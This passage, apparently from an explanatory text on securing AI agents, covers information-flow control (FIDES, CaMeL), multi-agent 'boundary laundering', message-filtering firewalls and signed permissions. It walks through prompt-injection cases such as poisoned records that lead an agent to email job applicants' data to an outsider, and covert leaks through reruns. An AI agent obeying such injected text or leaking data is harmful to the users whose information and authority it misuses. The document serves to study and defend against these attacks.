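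CaMeL's records are a form of information-flow control, a method from the 1970s in which software labels data and uses the labels to restrict where the data can go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that applies this method to an agent that still chooses each step as it goes.

Each piece of data has a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it, and an integrity label, which shows whether it is trusted. If an agent combines texts *x* and *y*, then

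readers(*xy*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

and the result is trusted only if both texts are. Suppose Maria, the travel company and the hotel may read her booking, but only Maria and the company may read her notes. A message based on both can't go to the hotel. One policy blocks such messages, and another blocks consequential actions that depend on untrusted data.

Applied simply, these rules would soon stop an agent from doing its job. Once Maria's assistant read the hotel's reply, everything in its context window would count as untrusted, and it could no longer book anything. FIDES therefore stores the untrusted part of a tool result in a variable and shows the agent's model only the variable's name. The agent can have an isolated model answer a question about the variable in a fixed format. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, which is too little for a payload, so a policy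 may let the agent act on it, although the answer can still be false.

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. Under the same strict policies, it completed 8% more tasks than a simple agent with labels when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's reasoning model o1. When Costa and colleagues switched the policies off, FIDES completed 6.3% fewer tasks than the simple agent because of its added complexity alone.

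### Gaps in the tracking

FIDES deliberately does not protect against everything an attacker could infer from which actions the agent takes. CaMeL tries to track such indirect flows, but Garby and colleagues found two leaks. First, CaMeL marks a variable as secret only if a step that changes it runs, so if a program leaves a variable unchanged because a bank balance is high, the interpreter still treats that variable as public. Second, CaMeL reruns programs that fail but doesn't track what the failures reveal. If each rerun revealed one bit, an attacker would need about 30 reruns to learn a nine-digit passport number (log₂ 10⁹ ≈ 29.9).

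These leaks are hard for an outsider to exploit, because the privileged model writes the program from the user's request alone, and that program would have to contain the right flaw. They matter more as evidence against the claim that CaMeL's protection is guaranteed. Garby and colleagues built their own agent in a small programming language and used a computer to prove that the language's tracking is correct. The agent completed about as many of AgentDojo's banking tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs.

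Dongol also has computer-checked results on this design. Without tracking, a planner and a quarantined model can leak private notes, because an injection can make the quarantined model copy them into a reply that the program then sends. In the same example, CaMeL-style tracking prevents the leak unless the attacker can see the full text of requests that the software refused, so an error log that outsiders can read could undo the protection.

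*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check before the program starts. CaMeL's policies apply to one tool call at a time, so it may detect only at the last step that a required approval is missing. *CaMeLoT* converts the program into a simplified map of all its possible paths and checks the whole map against rules such as "no payment before Maria has confirmed the price". If a path breaks a rule, the privileged model gets a description of that path and tries to repair the program. Because the map is simplified, the check sometimes rejects safe programs, particularly those with loops.

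### When protected agents call one another

Protecting each agent separately does not protect the system. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three agents, each running CaMeL on GPT-5.2. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. A database agent fetched the records, which contained an instruction to email them to an outsider. The orchestrator's program put a summary of the records into a message to a notification agent. The privileged models of the first two agents never received the instruction, but the notification agent's privileged model received it as part of its user's request and wrote a program with an extra line that sent the email.

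Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that any hierarchy of two or more agents with an untrusted data source makes it possible for at least one user request, provided the agents are flexible enough to pass results to one another.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives every call between agents two channels. One carries the instruction, which the receiving agent's privileged model reads. The other carries data, which that model can pass to tools but can't read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool result. Maria's orchestrator could then tell the booking agent to book the car described in a variable, while the web page's text stayed inside it.

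They divided AgentDojo's tools among teams of agents and ran 949 attacks on each model. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

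Separate protection looks nearly sufficient in the middle column, probably in part because AgentDojo's attacks were designed for single agents. An attacker who targeted the boundary would probably succeed more often, as the Slack example suggests. Every successful attack in that column used boundary laundering. On the maintenance tasks, adding the second channel lowered performance by an average of 3.2 percentage points beyond the drop caused by CaMeL itself.

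### Turning messages into forms

Multi-CaMeL needs all agents to follow the same protocol under one orchestrator. A hotel's booking agent, however, belongs to someone else and can send any text. For such agents, *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) puts a filter between them and the user's assistant. The filter turns each message into a structured form.

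For each domain, such as travel, a model draws up the form in advance from harmless sample conversations. Its fields accept only fixed options, numbers, dates and a few names. When a message arrives, another model fills in the form, and ordinary software deletes anything that doesn't fit. Names become placeholders such as "hotel_3", so a hotel can't hide an instruction in its name. Maria's assistant would learn from the hotel agent's reply that late check-in is possible, but it wouldn't see the threat to release the room, because the form has no field for it.

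A second filter edits Maria's own data before her assistant reads it. It might replace a home address with "the Paris area" or an exact age with "adult". The filter never receives the other agent's messages, so they can't change what it removes.

The researchers tested both filters on the ConVerse conversations. The table shows attack success rates in percent for GPT-5 on travel planning.

| Filters in use | Attacks on privacy | Attacks on decisions and actions |
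|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5 | 55.3 |
| User's data only | 29.3 | 30.8 |
| Incoming messages only | 20.7 | 1.1 |
| Both | 7.8 | 3.3 |

The difference between 1.1% and 3.3% is within the margin of error. For most of the models tested, the travel plans were as good as before or slightly better. On half of the test users, 67.3% of privacy attacks succeeded against a filter that either passed each item of data in full or blocked it, compared with 5.5% against the two new filters.

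About three quarters of the remaining attacks on decisions were offers that fit the form but didn't suit the user. The hotel's overpriced airport car or a false price would get through the same way. The filters also depend on the subject being predictable. A form can cover most of what a hotel needs to communicate, but two agents debugging a program together would need mostly free text.

### Narrower rights and signed messages

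A narrower right could protect Maria's card from her own booking subagent, which a list of permitted tools can't do. The travel company's software could give the subagent a token for a single payment of up to €40 to one named transfer firm. This is Hardy's capability with limits added. If the subagent then followed a web page's instruction to verify the card elsewhere, the payment would fail. But the firm's name must come from Maria or a vetted list, because if the orchestrator copied it from the browsing agent's report, the attacker could name their own firm.

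In *Bounded Agents* (2026), researchers tested limits on delegated rights by inserting the malicious tool call themselves, as if the agent had already been hijacked, rather than trying to persuade the model to make it. The result therefore depends mainly on the software that enforces the limits and hardly at all on how easily the model can be manipulated. The researchers report that the limits lowered performance by 8.6 percentage points in interactive use.

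A sender computes a signature from a message and a secret key, and the receiver checks it with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this text. It stops an outsider from altering the hotel agent's messages or sending others in its name, and it gives Maria evidence in a later dispute.

A signature doesn't show that the text is true or that the sender is allowed to make the request. A hijacked hotel agent signs the demand for Maria's passport number with the hotel's real key. A fraudster can also register a company with a name like the hotel's and sign its messages correctly.

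Signatures can help an agent check whether an action is authorised. The forged email quote in which Michelle seemed to approve a reply worked because the assistant had no way to check it. If the assistant had accepted Michelle's permission only with her signature, the forgery would have failed. The signed permission would also have to state what it covers, because an attacker could otherwise reuse a genuine signature for something she never approved.

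### When an agent has to act on what it reads

Abdelnabi and colleagues object that CaMeL and FIDES rely on a trusted request to determine the agent's actions, while an agent that deals with other agents has to respond to what they tell it. For example, if a hotel is full and its agent suggests a sister hotel, the user's assistant should follow up on the suggestion. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to complete today's tasks in a to-do app, where the data contains the instructions.

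Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests support the objection. Most of the ordinary tasks that CaMeL and multi-CaMeL failed went wrong because the agent had committed to a program before seeing any data. Some programs also used the wrong data. When a subagent couldn't find records for the requested period, it returned those for a nearby one, and the parent's program didn't detect the substitution. Maria's assistant could book a room for the wrong night this way, even without an attacker.

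A planner can prepare for some surprises by writing branches, such as "if the hotel is full, ask for alternatives". The attacker then can't add a new branch but can influence which one runs, an attack Peters-Gill and colleagues call branch steering. Stronger models seem to write better programs, since multi-CaMeL generally reduced their performance less. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the approach to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where planning ahead is even harder.

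Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think the objection matters little for an email assistant, because the choice and order of its actions should rarely depend on what strangers write. That is plausible for Maria's question about check-in, which needs only a yes or no, but much less so for a negotiation over several turns, where the assistant would either stop often to ask Maria or need a looser policy. The impossibility proof also still applies to a false address that looks exactly like a real one, however well the software separates instructions from data.

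### Products and official guidance

Many companies run agents without this separation. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, a post from the security company Sophos, McKerchar writes that agents in businesses often have all three dangerous abilities. The fixes Willison lists mostly blocked one way for data to leave a product and left its basic design unchanged.

Coding agents have moved away from asking a person to approve each step. Willison reported in 2026 that Anthropic had made auto mode, in which Claude Code goes ahead without asking each time, the default for most of its subscription plans. He took this as a sign of the company's confidence in the feature. The choice makes sense if users would otherwise approve everything blindly, but it leaves security more dependent on the automatic checks.

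OWASP ranks prompt injection as the most significant risk for applications built on language models, according to Nikolaou and colleagues. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects these models to remain confusable deputies, meaning that others can trick them into misusing their authority. If so, owners have to limit that authority, and should not give an agent any power they could not tolerate a stranger having.
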